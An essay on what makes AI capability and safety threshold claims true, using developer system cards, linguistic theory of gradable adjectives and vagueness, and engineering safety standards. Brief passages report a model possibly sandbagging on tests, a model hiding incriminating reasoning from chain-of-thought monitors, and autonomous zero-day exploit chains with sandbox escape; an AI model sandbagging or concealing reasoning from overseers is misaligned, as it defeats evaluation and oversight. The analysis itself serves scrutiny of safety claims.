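# When Is It True That an AI System Has Crossed a Safety or Capability Threshold?

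## What a threshold claim is and what can be asked of it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could do serious harm, then publish short statements about what they found. A threshold claim is a statement that a system has, has not, or may have reached a stated level of capability, danger or safety. Examples are "This model meets the High threshold for cybersecurity" and "This model is safe to release". People inside and outside the company act on these claims, although it is often unclear what would make one false.

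The levels come from a safety framework, a developer's published policy that defines thresholds and what the developer must do when a model reaches one. OpenAI first published its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and has described it as a guide for identifying progress in capability and planning the company's response. By 2026 OpenAI was assigning its models levels in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is roughly a model's ability to advance AI research. The levels that come up most are High and, above it, Critical.

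To decide which level a model has reached, a developer runs capability evaluations, which are tests of what a system can do. Some are benchmarks, or fixed sets of scored tasks, and others rely on the judgement of experts who work with the model. The developer reports the results in a system card, a long document published alongside a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on training data, the company's internal use of the models, the assessment under the framework, and safeguards. Its headings also separate evaluations "used to assess" a particular level from "additional informational assessments", so readers can tell which tests OpenAI relied on.

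Most threshold claims come from developers describing their own models. Outside evaluators also publish findings. For example, SecureBio, which tests how far AI models could help someone misuse biology, published *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Customers, journalists, critics and governments are among the readers. Before launching its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI briefed the US government on what they could do and, at the government's request, began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners.

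### The determinations of November 2026

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released two models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient one for everyday work. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reproduces the determinations from the system card. OpenAI found that both models meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry. For self-improvement, it "determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold" and that Sol "does not reach" it.

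OpenAI added that Astra is therefore the first model it is deploying externally that meets this threshold. The word "externally" leaves open whether OpenAI was already using such a model internally. Within a week, OpenAI released another GPT-6.2 model, in a version dated 23 November, for ordinary conversation in ChatGPT. *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, an article on the Polish technology site Geekweek, reports that this model also meets the High threshold for self-improvement.

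"Determined" can describe either a finding or a ruling. When a doctor determines that a bone is broken, an X-ray can prove the doctor wrong. When a referee determines that a player is offside, the ruling stands for the rest of the match even if the replay contradicts it. OpenAI introduces its determinations with "Based on the assessment below", which makes them sound like findings. But OpenAI also wrote the framework, applies it to its own products, and uses the result to set how it will handle the model, which is closer to a ruling. The press tends to restate the claim in a way that avoids this distinction. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the card "rates" Astra at High, which anyone can check by opening the card, but checking whether Astra meets the threshold takes much more work.

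The verdict also separates the two models much more sharply than the measurements around it do. In its launch post, OpenAI reported that Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the company Cognition, at about a fifth of the cost. This is consistent with the verdict, since a model can match another on that benchmark and trail it in AI research. Still, when two models score close together on one scale and fall on opposite sides of a line on another, a reader is entitled to ask what separated them.

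### The forms a claim can take

The plainest threshold claim is that a model "meets the threshold", as OpenAI concluded about GPT-6.2 Astra. The claim describes the model, and it is false if the model falls short of what the threshold requires.

The verdict that GPT-6.2 Sol "does not reach the threshold" also describes the model, but it is harder to support. One successful demonstration can show that a model is able to do something, whereas a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly or gave up early. Elicitation is the evaluators' term for the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and effort used to draw out a system's best performance.

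A developer can also make a precautionary designation, which means treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold without asserting that it has. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" all three models in the family, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. In the next sentence, it wrote that none of them "reach" the High threshold in self-improvement. The first statement describes OpenAI's conduct, so it would be true even if all three models fell short of High, whereas the second describes the models themselves. OpenAI used the same wording as in the first statement for the updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna that August.

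The caution in that verb was soon lost. In a separate statement in August, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold". *OpenAI is cleaning up a risk it helped create*, a report in the newsletter The Deep View, uses nearly the same wording. A reader who had not seen the July card would take this for a finding about the model, though OpenAI may have meant only that it had placed the model in the High category.

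That August statement was mainly about GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, and it is an example of the next form of claim. OpenAI wrote that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Critical capabilities here are, roughly, the ability to find and use unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The sentence describes the state of OpenAI's evidence, so it can be true whether the model is above or below the threshold. When OpenAI concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra did meet the Critical threshold, it therefore did not need to retract the earlier sentence.

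The last form is "acceptably safe for a purpose". A full version would name a model, its safeguards, its users and what they will use it for, and would state that the remaining risk is tolerable. OpenAI's 2026 statements come close to this but fall short. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI wrote that it had put safeguards in place "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks". That sentence doesn't specify how much risk reduction is sufficient, and it states the aim of the safeguards without claiming that they achieve it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claimed that the model was "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. This specifies a class of uses, but it is a comparison, and a model can be much safer than its predecessor and still too dangerous.

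The choice of test can narrow a safety claim too. OpenAI ran its safety evaluations for the August versions of GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning settings on offer, which it said capture the vast majority of usage. That is a sensible way to learn about ordinary use, but a claim based on those results covers only ordinary use, even if its author doesn't say so.

### Sentence, proposition and context

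A painter with a four-metre ladder looks at a windowsill three metres up and says, "The ladder is long enough." A roofer then borrows the ladder, looks at a gutter six metres up, and says the same words. The painter seems to be right and the roofer wrong, though the sentence and the ladder are the same.

Philosophers of language call what a speaker asserts with a sentence a proposition, and it is the proposition that is true or false. Its truth condition is what the world would have to be like for it to be true. The context is the speaker, the audience, the purpose and the shared assumptions at the time of speaking. On the natural reading, the painter's context supplies "to reach the sill" and the roofer's supplies "to reach the gutter", so they used one sentence to assert two propositions with different truth conditions. Some philosophers hold instead that both speakers asserted the same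 minimal proposition, and that context only explains what each meant to convey. This disagreement seems to matter more when the word is "safe" or "capable" than when it is "long".

Different sentences can also express the same proposition. "Sol does not reach the High threshold" and "Sol falls below that level" presumably do, as long as the writers mean the same threshold.

The model's name in a threshold claim may refer to different things depending on context. SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. One lacked the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous biology, and another had no biological safeguards at all. An early variant without classifiers rarely refused SecureBio's requests about evading biosecurity screening, whereas the variants with full production safeguards always refused. "Astra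 refuses these requests" was therefore true of the production variants and false of the early one in the same week. Claims about dangerous capability usually concern the underlying model, while claims about safety usually concern the product with its safeguards on. A report that switches between the two without saying so can contradict itself, or appear to.

### Four questions

Reports on AI models tend to conflate four questions that are separate in the ladder example. The first is what the speaker asserted, and the second is whether it is true. The third is whether the speaker had good enough evidence to assert it, which philosophers call warrant. A painter who glanced at the ladder from across the yard and happened to be right said something true without warrant. If he had measured carefully with a misprinted tape, he might have had warrant for something false. The fourth is the practical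 question of whether he should climb. The answer depends partly on the length of the ladder, but also on the wind, whether anyone is holding the foot, and what he would land on.

All of these arise for GPT-6.2 Astra. What OpenAI asserted depends on what the High threshold for self-improvement requires. Geekweek explains it as the ability to give real support to, and speed up, research on the next generation of AI under human supervision. That is a journalist's paraphrase, and only OpenAI's own wording can settle what the threshold requires. Whether the assertion is true depends on what Astra can do.

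Whether a threshold claim is warranted depends on the tests, and the evidence in this area is uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports measurements of the company's coding agents, AI systems that program on their own. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures describe the agents in use at OpenAI and do not compare Astra with Sol. If two readers nevertheless took them as evidence for a self-improvement claim, one might find 46% ample and the other far too low. They would agree about the measurements but disagree about how much "High" requires, and running the test again would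 not resolve that.

Mowshowitz treats the correctness of a threshold determination, the evidence for it and the company's response as separate questions. On self-improvement, he accepts OpenAI's determination, which he expected, and credits the company for admitting it, but he doubts that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when it mattered most. On biology, he questions the evidence. Scores had slipped slightly on the High-level tests and risen a little on the Critical-level tests. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating, but he isn't confident, because he worries that a model that recognises a test may deliberately perform below its ability (sandbagging). If that happened, the low scores would be poor evidence either way.

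### What hangs on the answer

Safeguards follow directly from threshold claims. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August, it kept the existing safeguards because it assessed the new versions as belonging at the same levels. OpenAI also acted on a "cannot rule out" claim, which left the model's actual level open. According to The Deep View, it set up isolated testing environments, restricted network and tool access, paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet the new security measures, and extended its monitoring.

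In OpenAI's usage, "meets the Critical threshold" does not entail "unsafe to release". In September, OpenAI described its preparations to release GPT-6 Astra, a model at the Critical level, safely while being open about the remaining risks. It has since released the GPT-6.2 pair at the same level. Meeting the threshold obliges the company to add protections, though EconoTimes notes that the stricter cyber safeguards on the new models may get in the way of some legitimate security research. If a developer wrongly reports that a model falls below a threshold, the public goes without protection. If it wrongly reports that a model meets one, defenders go without a tool.

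The wording can also matter in court. In November 2026 EconoTimes reported that California nonprofits had sued seven legal entities across five developer groups, seeking a bar on the development or deployment of more capable systems. A judge who granted such a bar would have to decide which systems count as more capable, and the developers' published claims would be an obvious source of evidence. If a company publishes a claim that its system "does not reach" a threshold, future opponents can test that claim, whether or not a statute required the company to make it.

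Someone checking or writing a threshold claim can start by asking whether the threshold's wording sets a standard that two readers would apply in the same way. They can then decide whether the claim is true or false outright or only relative to a purpose and a context. Next, they can consider the details that a test leaves open, such as the success rate that counts as being able to do a task, the amount of elicitation and the scoring method. Disputes between evaluators, and cases in which the developer has rewritten the threshold since making the claim, are worth taking up only after these steps. The checker can then separate the truth of the claim from the evidence for it and from any precaution the developer took. The last step is to choose whether the published sentence has to be literally true, warranted, or not misleading to the people who will read it.

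## Finding where the wording sets its standard

A reader can check a threshold's wording by marking every word that can apply to a greater or lesser degree and noting where its cut-off comes from. The cut-offs for "all" and "zero" are part of what the words mean. "Many" and "hardened" apply only once someone has decided how many or how hard, and whoever wrote the threshold may not have done so.

Linguists have studied how such words get their cut-offs, and their work helps a checker decide which marks matter most.

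### How gradable words get a standard

"Tall" is the textbook case. On the usual account, the adjective pairs each thing with a degree on a scale, here its height, and the plain form compares that degree with a standard:

"x is tall" is true in context c if and only if height(x) ≥ s(c)

Here s(c) is the standard that the context supplies. A man of 1.80 metres is tall among jockeys but not at a basketball trial. The comparative "x is taller than y" needs no standard. It is true if and only if height(x) > height(y), so two people who disagree about whether x or y is tall can still settle who is taller with a tape measure.

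Christopher Kennedy's *Vagueness and Grammar* (2007) classifies "tall" as a relative adjective. Heights have no natural maximum to serve as the standard, so the context has to provide one. "Full" and "flat" are absolute adjectives, because their scales have a maximum and that maximum is the standard. A glass is full when there is no room left in it. Some absolute adjectives use the bottom of the scale instead, so any bend at all makes a rod bent. On Kennedy's view, people who call a car park with a few bumps flat are speaking loosely, and the standard for "flat" hasn't changed.

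Evaluative adjectives have a further complication, which Silk's *Evaluational Adjectives* separates from the question of standards. Two people arguing about whether a cake is tasty may disagree about how tasty a cake must be to count, as with "tall". But they may also disagree about how tasty this cake is, even when they have eaten the same slice and agree on everything in it. The scale itself depends on a body of tastes, values or norms. In the notation above, a measure m that varies with the context c replaces the fixed measure height(x), and "x is tastier than y" is true if and only if m_c(x) > m_c(y). Because the comparative still depends on context, it doesn't settle the argument as "taller" does.

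Silk's evidence is partly about which sentences sound natural. "I find Alice's cake tastier than Bert's" sounds natural, while "I find Bert taller than Ed" sounds odd. Like "tasty", "beautiful" sounds natural in this construction, and so, less obviously, does "likely".

Silk also distinguishes this dependence on values from having several dimensions. "Healthy" covers blood pressure, cholesterol and much else, and two people may rank the same two patients differently because they weigh these differently. An adjective can depend on values even when only one dimension matters. For example, people might agree that sweetness alone decides which coffee is better but disagree about how sweet is too sweet.

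### "Safe", "dangerous" and "capable"

Rotstein and Winter (2004), in *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives*, argue that "safe" describes the absence of danger and "dangerous" the presence of some, so the two are not a matched pair as "tall" and "short" are. Their evidence is that "almost safe" and "slightly dangerous" sound fine, while "almost dangerous" and "slightly safe" sound strained. They explain this by giving the two words different standards on one scale of danger. Something is safe if its degree of danger is no greater than zero, while the standard for "dangerous" can lie anywhere on the scale.

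The zero in question is the "zero degree of danger" in the given context, so things can still be safe. An older example of the same kind is a knife that is clean enough for the kitchen but not for surgery. Context still affects what counts as "safe", but it does so by deciding which dangers are too small to count, not by picking a point partway up the scale.

Something can also be neither safe nor dangerous. Rotstein and Winter describe a bumpy road that is certainly not safe but is only almost dangerous, because a careful driver could cope with it. So a developer that reports finding no dangerous capability in a model has not reported that the model is safe.

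Sassoon's *Tests of scale structure theory in dimensional and multidimensional adjectives* adds that "safe" by default means safe in every respect. If you know only that a neighbourhood has some big enough danger, you can deny that it is safe without knowing whether the danger is robbery or something else. Each respect has its own standard, so a neighbourhood with some robbery can still count as safe in that respect if robbery is rare enough, and as safe overall if it meets the other standards too.

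Phrases with "except" support the same conclusion. "Healthy except for high cholesterol" is natural, and "sick except for normal cholesterol" is not, because an exception needs a generalisation. In an earlier study of 1,300 naturally occurring uses of "except" with eight pairs of opposites, Sassoon found that the positive adjectives mostly meant "in every respect" and the negative ones mostly meant "in at least one respect". This is evidence about everyday English, and a developer can define "safe" more narrowly, but most readers of a launch post will understand the word in its everyday sense.

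One serious failure can refute "safe", and one serious danger can establish "dangerous". An average can hide such a failure. Suppose an evaluator scores a model's safety on ten risks from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest, and it gets 1 on nine of them and 0.1 on biology. The average is 0.91, which looks excellent, but the product is 0.1. Sassoon suggests that health works like a product, since one life-threatening disease pulls it below any plausible standard. "Safe" also seems to work more like a product than an average.

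The standard for "safer" is no easier to find than the standard for "safe". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists attempts to talk it out of its rules much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and stays within its authorised scope more reliably. It also reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors for misbehaviour, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Whether Astra is safer overall depends on how much weight the reader gives to its better behaviour on these tests and to its being harder to monitor, just as with the two patients. Danger also depends on how likely a harm is, so if "likely" varies with a person's norms for judging evidence, as Silk holds, "safe" does too.

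"Capable" on its own is a relative adjective with no natural maximum, so "a highly capable model" means little without a comparison. "Capable of" is more definite because a task follows it, but it leaves open how often the model has to succeed and how much help the testers can give it. Those are questions about test design. The word "can" in a threshold leaves the same questions open.

### The Critical threshold, phrase by phrase

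On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI said a model meets this threshold if it satisfies either of two conditions. Under the exploit condition, the model can find and write "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". It has to manage this "without human intervention", and the targets have to be "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maintainers don't yet know about. Under the attack condition, the model needs only "a high level desired goal" to plan a cyberattack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, using "novel strategies".

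As the name of a level, "Critical" is more like "diabetic" than like a gradable word. A diabetes diagnosis rests on several criteria, but as Silk points out, nobody is diabetic in some respects but not others. Questions of degree come from the words in the level's conditions.

| Phrase | Where the standard comes from | What the checker still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| "functional" | The word itself | Whether the exploit works when someone runs it |
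| "zero-day" | The word itself | Whether the maintainers already knew of the flaw |
| "all severity levels" | The word "all", plus a severity scale | Which scale, and whether the successes cover every level of it |
| "many" | Context | How many systems are enough, and whether to count products or machines |
| "hardened" | Context | How much protection a system needs to qualify |
| "critical" (of systems) | Context | How much has to depend on the system |
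| "without human intervention" | The word "without" | Whether starting the model and giving it tools counts as intervening |
| "novel" (attack condition) | Context | New to the model, to the target, or to the whole field |
| "high level" (attack condition) | Context | How much detail the instruction may contain |

Before treating a word as open to interpretation, a checker should see whether the framework defines it elsewhere, such as in a glossary.

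Like "full", "without human intervention" sets its standard at the end of a scale, in this case no help at all. No model could meet that standard literally, because somebody always has to start the model and connect it to a target. The sensible reading excludes this preparation and allows no help afterward. A checker who adopts this reading should write it down, because a reader who draws the line between preparation and help in a different place may reach a different verdict on the same run.

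OpenAI also gave a plain-language version that differs from the condition. In it, Astra looks for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and works out how to exploit them without anyone "guiding each step". A model that needed help at every fifth step would satisfy this version but fail the condition. The plain version also adds "with the right tools and access" and omits the severity levels and the requirement that the systems be critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, changes the ways of exploiting the flaws to "new ways". These changes probably just come from writing for a general audience, but a reader who checks the evidence against the paraphrase is checking a different claim, with a requirement on human help that is easier to meet.

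### What the evidence for Astra settles

OpenAI based its conclusion on automated benchmarks and expert assessments. The most striking result is a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because the vulnerabilities are known, the score is not direct evidence about "zero-day" exploits. The model's ability could also improve beyond what the test can measure.

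OpenAI was also worried about contamination, meaning that the test's flaws or their solutions might have appeared in a model's training data. So it built an internal version from 20 flaws that had been disclosed more recently, all of high severity and all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On these, Astra got the target to run code that Astra had chosen much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens (the units of text a model produces). This shows that Astra is ahead of Sol, but not whether either model is past the standard.

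Astra also found and used two zero-day flaws during that evaluation, which bears more directly on the condition. It used them in an exploit chain, a series of exploits in which each opens the way for the next. Nobody had planted the flaws in the test, and OpenAI said it was reporting them to the maintainers. OpenAI notes that the Astra results reflect the access it gives through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, and not the default product. An ordinary customer may not be able to reproduce them.

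The expert-led assessments used a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and built a full exploit chain. Opening an HTML file triggered the chain, which escaped the sandbox (the sealed area where a browser runs web pages) and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to root, the account with complete control.

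This settles "functional" and "zero-day", because the exploits worked and the flaws were previously unknown. "Hardened" is close to settled, because a browser with a working sandbox is hardened by most people's standards. Anyone who wants a stricter standard needs to name a better-protected kind of system that Astra would have to break. "Critical" is arguable, because a great deal depends on browsers, but they aren't critical in the way a power station is.

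"All severity levels" is unproven if taken literally. The internal set contained only high-severity flaws, and severity scales mainly grade how bad the consequences would be, so success on these flaws doesn't strictly imply success on less severe ones. But it would be unreasonable to withhold the Critical label for that reason. The phrase's natural purpose is to ensure that the worst flaws are included, and on that reading the browser chain is substantial evidence that the requirement is met.

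"Without human intervention" is harder to judge. "Expert-led" could mean that experts chose the targets and judged the results while Astra worked alone, or that they steered it when it got stuck. OpenAI didn't specify which in its announcement, and whether Astra met the condition depends on the answer. A log of what the experts typed during the runs would show which happened.

The phrase "many systems" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to products or machines. The examples OpenAI describes involve one browser, one operating system and one JavaScript engine, which is itself a component of a browser. That is two or three products, but it could be a very large number of machines, since one flaw in a popular browser exposes everyone who uses it. OpenAI presented these results as examples, so it may have had others, but the ones it published do not show many products.

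The evidence for the attack condition is weaker. Exploiting a new flaw doesn't make the attack strategy new, and escaping a browser's sandbox and going from a user account to root are both established kinds of attack. Both chains also end with control of a machine, whereas an attacker with a real goal would go on to steal or destroy something. This doesn't undermine OpenAI's claim, because either condition is enough, but the claim then depends on the exploit condition, and mostly on its words "many" and "without human intervention".

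### When "many" has no clear edge

Suppose the experts' logs show that Astra worked alone, and everyone agrees to count products. The checker then has a number but still has to decide whether it counts as "many".

The word "many" is vague because it has borderline cases. One system is clearly not many and a hundred clearly are, but for some numbers in between, the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even to someone who knows all the facts. Vagueness is different from dependence on context. Even when context makes clear that "many" means many for hardened systems, which are hard to break, rather than many for grains of rice, the word still has borderline cases.

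Vague words lead to an old paradox. In Silk's example, someone with one cent isn't rich, and one more cent never makes a person rich who wasn't already, so nobody is rich. Similarly, if breaking into n systems isn't breaking into many, then surely breaking into n + 1 isn't either, and by repeating this step we conclude that a hundred isn't many. These conclusions are false, so something in the argument is wrong, but philosophers disagree about what.

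On the epistemic account, which Timothy Williamson defends in *Vagueness* (1994), the step from n to n + 1 fails somewhere. There is an exact number at which "many" begins to apply, but we can't know what it is. "Astra meets Critical" is then either true or false, even in a borderline case. The account's main attraction is that it preserves ordinary logic. Its drawback is that we have to believe that the way people use the word "many" picks out, say, seven and not eight, though no one could say how. Williamson replies that meaning can depend on use in ways too complicated for us to trace.

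Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine's work in the 1970s, hold that usage leaves a vague word's cut-off undecided within a range. They consider every sharp cut-off consistent with the clear cases. A sentence is true if it is true on all of these cut-offs, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

For example, suppose that the admissible cut-offs for "many" run from 3 to 10, that N is the number of hardened systems Astra can break into unaided, and that nothing else in the condition is in doubt. Then "Astra satisfies the exploit condition" is true if N ≥ 10, false if N < 3, and neither true nor false if N is from 3 to 9. "Astra either satisfies it or doesn't" is true whatever N is, because it holds at every admissible cut-off. "If a model that breaks five systems satisfies it, so does a model that breaks six" is true for the same reason. Oddly, "there is a number at which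 many begins" is also true, although no particular number makes it true. Critics regard this as a reason to reject the account. They also point out that the ends of the range from 3 to 10 are themselves vague.

On both accounts, a checker can start by trying the strictest reasonable reading and then the loosest. If a model meets the threshold on the strictest reading of every open word, "meets" is true on both accounts. If it fails on the loosest, "meets" is false. The accounts disagree only about cases in between. With N at 5, Williamson would say that OpenAI's statement is either true or false but that OpenAI can't know which, while a supervaluationist would say that neither that statement nor "does not meet" is true.

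More testing filled the gap in evidence behind OpenAI's "cannot rule out" statement in August, but here it can only measure N, not determine how large N must be to count as "many". Someone has to decide that, and whoever wrote the framework is in the best position to do so. The decision should preferably come before the results, because a company that picks the number afterwards can pick one that gives the answer it wants.

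### Thresholds with a number in them

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, avoids the problem of words like "many" by counting operations. It defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. A developer can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their actual speed and their running time. If 20,000 chips each perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second, together they perform 4 × 10^19 a second, and the run crosses the threshold after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

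The law also counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" by the developer, and the word "material" leaves a little room for argument. But this matters only for a model whose total is very near the threshold. For almost any other model, whether it crossed has a plain answer, which a court could reach without a theory of vagueness.

The number of operations used to train a model doesn't tell the developer whether the model is dangerous, because danger depends on what the model can do. Better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations, so a model below 10^26 may be more dangerous than an older one above it. A developer could also use 10^27 operations to train a model that is no use to an attacker. A speed limit works in the same way. Driving at 31 miles an hour in a 30 zone breaks the limit even on an empty road at noon, and driving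 at 25 is within the limit even when thick fog outside a school makes that speed dangerous.

SB 53 uses its threshold to decide which models its duties apply to, not to establish that a model is dangerous. It defines catastrophic risk separately, by reference to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. Those figures are also precise, but the developer must judge whether there is a "foreseeable and material" risk that its model will contribute materially to such an incident, and no one can count the victims of an incident that hasn't happened. A number makes a threshold easy to apply only if people can measure the quantity when they need the answer.

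The Critical threshold could have included numbers too. It could have required working exploits in, say, five of ten named products, with no human input after the first instruction. Two readers of the same logs would then nearly always agree on whether a model had passed, and developers would have a reason to publish the logs. But the list would go out of date as the products changed, a model could do well on the ten and badly elsewhere, or the reverse, and five would be no less arbitrary than 10^26. The word "many" keeps the threshold closer to the danger it is meant to catch, but someone has to judge each case. A developer that keeps the vague word can still publish the count with its verdict, so that readers with a different idea of "many" can see whether their reading would change the verdict.

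## Reading the claim as true or false outright: absolutism and minimalism

Absolutism is the view that a threshold claim is true or false without relation to any purpose or context. When a developer publishes how many hardened systems its model broke into and readers disagree about whether that is many, an absolutist thinks one side is simply right. On this view, whether a model is safe doesn't depend on who is asking or why, any more than whether 91 is prime does.

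The view appeals to people who have to check a company's statements, because under it the company can't explain afterwards that it meant "safe" in some special sense. But it is hard to find an absolute standard that ordinary words could plausibly have.

### Unger's argument about "flat"

Peter Unger argued in *Ignorance* (1975) that many ordinary words have an absolute standard that almost nothing meets. In his best-known example, something is flat only if nothing could be flatter. Chen (2025), in *Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism*, a memorandum for NASA, illustrates the consequence with a series of surfaces. A highway in the American Midwest is less flat than a dining table, which is less flat than a window, which is less flat than the polished reference surfaces that laboratories use. By Unger's standard, a surface isn't flat if a flatter one exists, and one nearly always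 does.

Stoutenburg, in *Unger’s Argument from Absolute Terms*, reconstructs Unger's linguistic evidence as a paraphrase test. "Very flat" can become "very nearly flat" without much strain, but "very bumpy" can't become "very nearly bumpy", because a nearly bumpy surface isn't bumpy. Similarly, if one surface is not as flat as another, then either the second is flat and the first isn't, or the first is further from being flat. In both cases at most one of them is flat. Unger explains this by saying that "flat" marks a limit. Surfaces can be more or less bumpy, but they can only be nearer to flat or further from it, and a surface is flat only if it is "not at all, or in the least, curved or bumpy".

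He then treated "certain" as another word of this kind, argued that knowing something requires being certain of it, and concluded that people know hardly anything. He suggested that people talk as if they know things because they are often close enough to knowing for practical purposes. Stoutenburg points out that this explanation doesn't automatically extend to what people say about roads and tables. An absolutist still has to explain why it is so often appropriate to say something plainly false.

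Critics replied that people call tables flat every day, and that everyday use settles what a word means. Stoutenburg objects that people also promise to be there in a minute when they know it will take five, yet "a minute" doesn't come to mean five minutes. Another critic, Fred Dretske, proposed that "flat" is absolute only relative to a standard, so a flat road has no bumps of the sort that count for roads. Stoutenburg answers that on the paraphrase test a road and a mirror can't both be flat if one has irregularities the other lacks.

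Unger's case is weaker where it relies on sentences such as "That is really flat, but it is not absolutely flat" sounding contradictory, because a sentence can sound wrong without being a contradiction. "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is" sounds absurd, yet it could easily be true. Stoutenburg grants this and asks the critics for a rival explanation that does as well as Unger's. David Lewis offered one, which Chen adopts. On his account, Unger raised the standard by mentioning smoother surfaces, and the highway was flat by the earlier standard. Unger had given up the absolute view by 1984. According to *Philosophical Relativity by Peter Unger*, a summary on the blog Whereof One Can Speak, he later held that "flat" has both an absolute and a contextual reading and that neither is better.

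### "Safe" as freedom from all possible harm

Rotstein and Winter's account of "safe" as the absence of danger has the shape that Unger gave to "flat", except that they let the context decide which dangers are too small to count. An absolutist withdraws that allowance:

"M is safe" is true if and only if no possible use of M leads to harm

Suppose a chatbot gives an answer that hurts someone once in ten million conversations, and people hold a hundred million conversations with it each month. It will hurt about ten people a month, and the chance of a month in which it hurts nobody is about 1 in 22,000. Few people would object to calling this chatbot unsafe. But an absolutist would call it unsafe even if it were a thousand times more reliable, because it could still hurt someone. An absolutist would also call a pocket calculator unsafe, because a nurse could use it to work out the wrong dose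 of a medicine. A model might meet the absolutist's standard if its developer had deleted every copy, because nobody could then use it.

Nearly every sentence of the form "M is safe" is therefore false, and nearly every sentence of the form "M is not safe" is true, so neither the company's claim nor the critic's denial helps a reader decide whether GPT-6 Astra deserves more worry than the calculator. Comparisons can still be informative, because "safer" can mean "more nearly safe". An absolutist could accept OpenAI's claim that Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol and add that neither model is safe.

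It isn't obvious that "safe" is an absolute term. A dealer who described a car as very safe would not accept "very nearly safe" as a paraphrase, so on Unger's own test "safe" looks less absolute than "flat" does. The evidence for absolutism is how people respond when pressed. Stoutenburg observes that a person who is sure where her car is will stop being sure when a friend points out that it may have been towed, and will think she shouldn't have been sure a moment earlier. A developer's spokesman asked about some unlikely misuse may similarly retreat from "it is safe" to "nothing is completely safe". An absolutist will take this as an admission that the first statement was false, but it could equally be a sign that the question had changed.

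### Why "can" has the opposite problem

Capability claims go wrong in the other direction. If no purpose or setting limits what counts, "M can do X" seems to need only one success:

"M can do X" is true if and only if M does X in at least one possible use

For an absolutist, a model is safe only if no harmful use of it exists, and it can do a task if any use of it succeeds. One working prompt is therefore enough to show that the model can do the task, even a prompt that contains a finished exploit and asks the model to copy it out.

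A rule against copying wouldn't help much, because language models usually choose their tokens partly at random. Suppose a program ignores its prompt and picks every token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. The chance that it writes one particular exploit 1,000 tokens long is 1 in 100,000^1,000, or 1 in 10^5,000. That isn't zero, so on the absolutist reading the program can write the exploit. "Does not reach the threshold" would then be false of any model whenever producing the right text is enough to reach the threshold, and OpenAI's verdict that GPT-6.2 Sol does not reach High might be false for reasons unrelated to Sol.

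An absolutist could demand success at every attempt instead. But then professional footballers can't score penalties, since all of them sometimes miss.

### Absolute and relative safety in engineering

Engineers faced the problem with "safe" long before language models existed. If no boiler counts as safe, the word doesn't help someone choose one. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, publish Guide 51 for the committees that write safety provisions into technical standards. The 1990 edition states that "There can be no absolute safety" and that even at the highest level of safety a product can only be "relatively safe" (ISO/IEC, 1990). It describes safety as a balance between freedom from risk and other demands on a product, such as usefulness, and notes that the levels of risk a society accepts can change.

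*Risk and Safety*, a page by the industrial sensor maker Keyence, gives the guide's later, relative definition of safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. According to a slide presentation by Billarand (2022), the 2014 edition explains a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Absolute safety remains only as an ideal to weigh against what is achievable.

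Billarand gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which considers how many people a cancer-causing chemical reaches. It therefore sets different targets for the risk to each person, and so different limits for the same pollutant. The same reasoning applies to AI models. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance per year of seriously harming each person who uses it, a lab that gives it to 500 of its own researchers should expect 0.0005 injuries a year, while a company that gives it to 100 million people should expect 100. A regulator could reasonably tolerate the first case and not the second, even though the risk to each user is the same.

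A relative standard can still give a definite verdict. In its vocabulary for electrical energy storage systems, the IEC asks engineers to define intolerable risk case by case. Once they have done so, a system is in a safe state if no conditions that might lead to such a risk can occur, and in an unsafe state otherwise.

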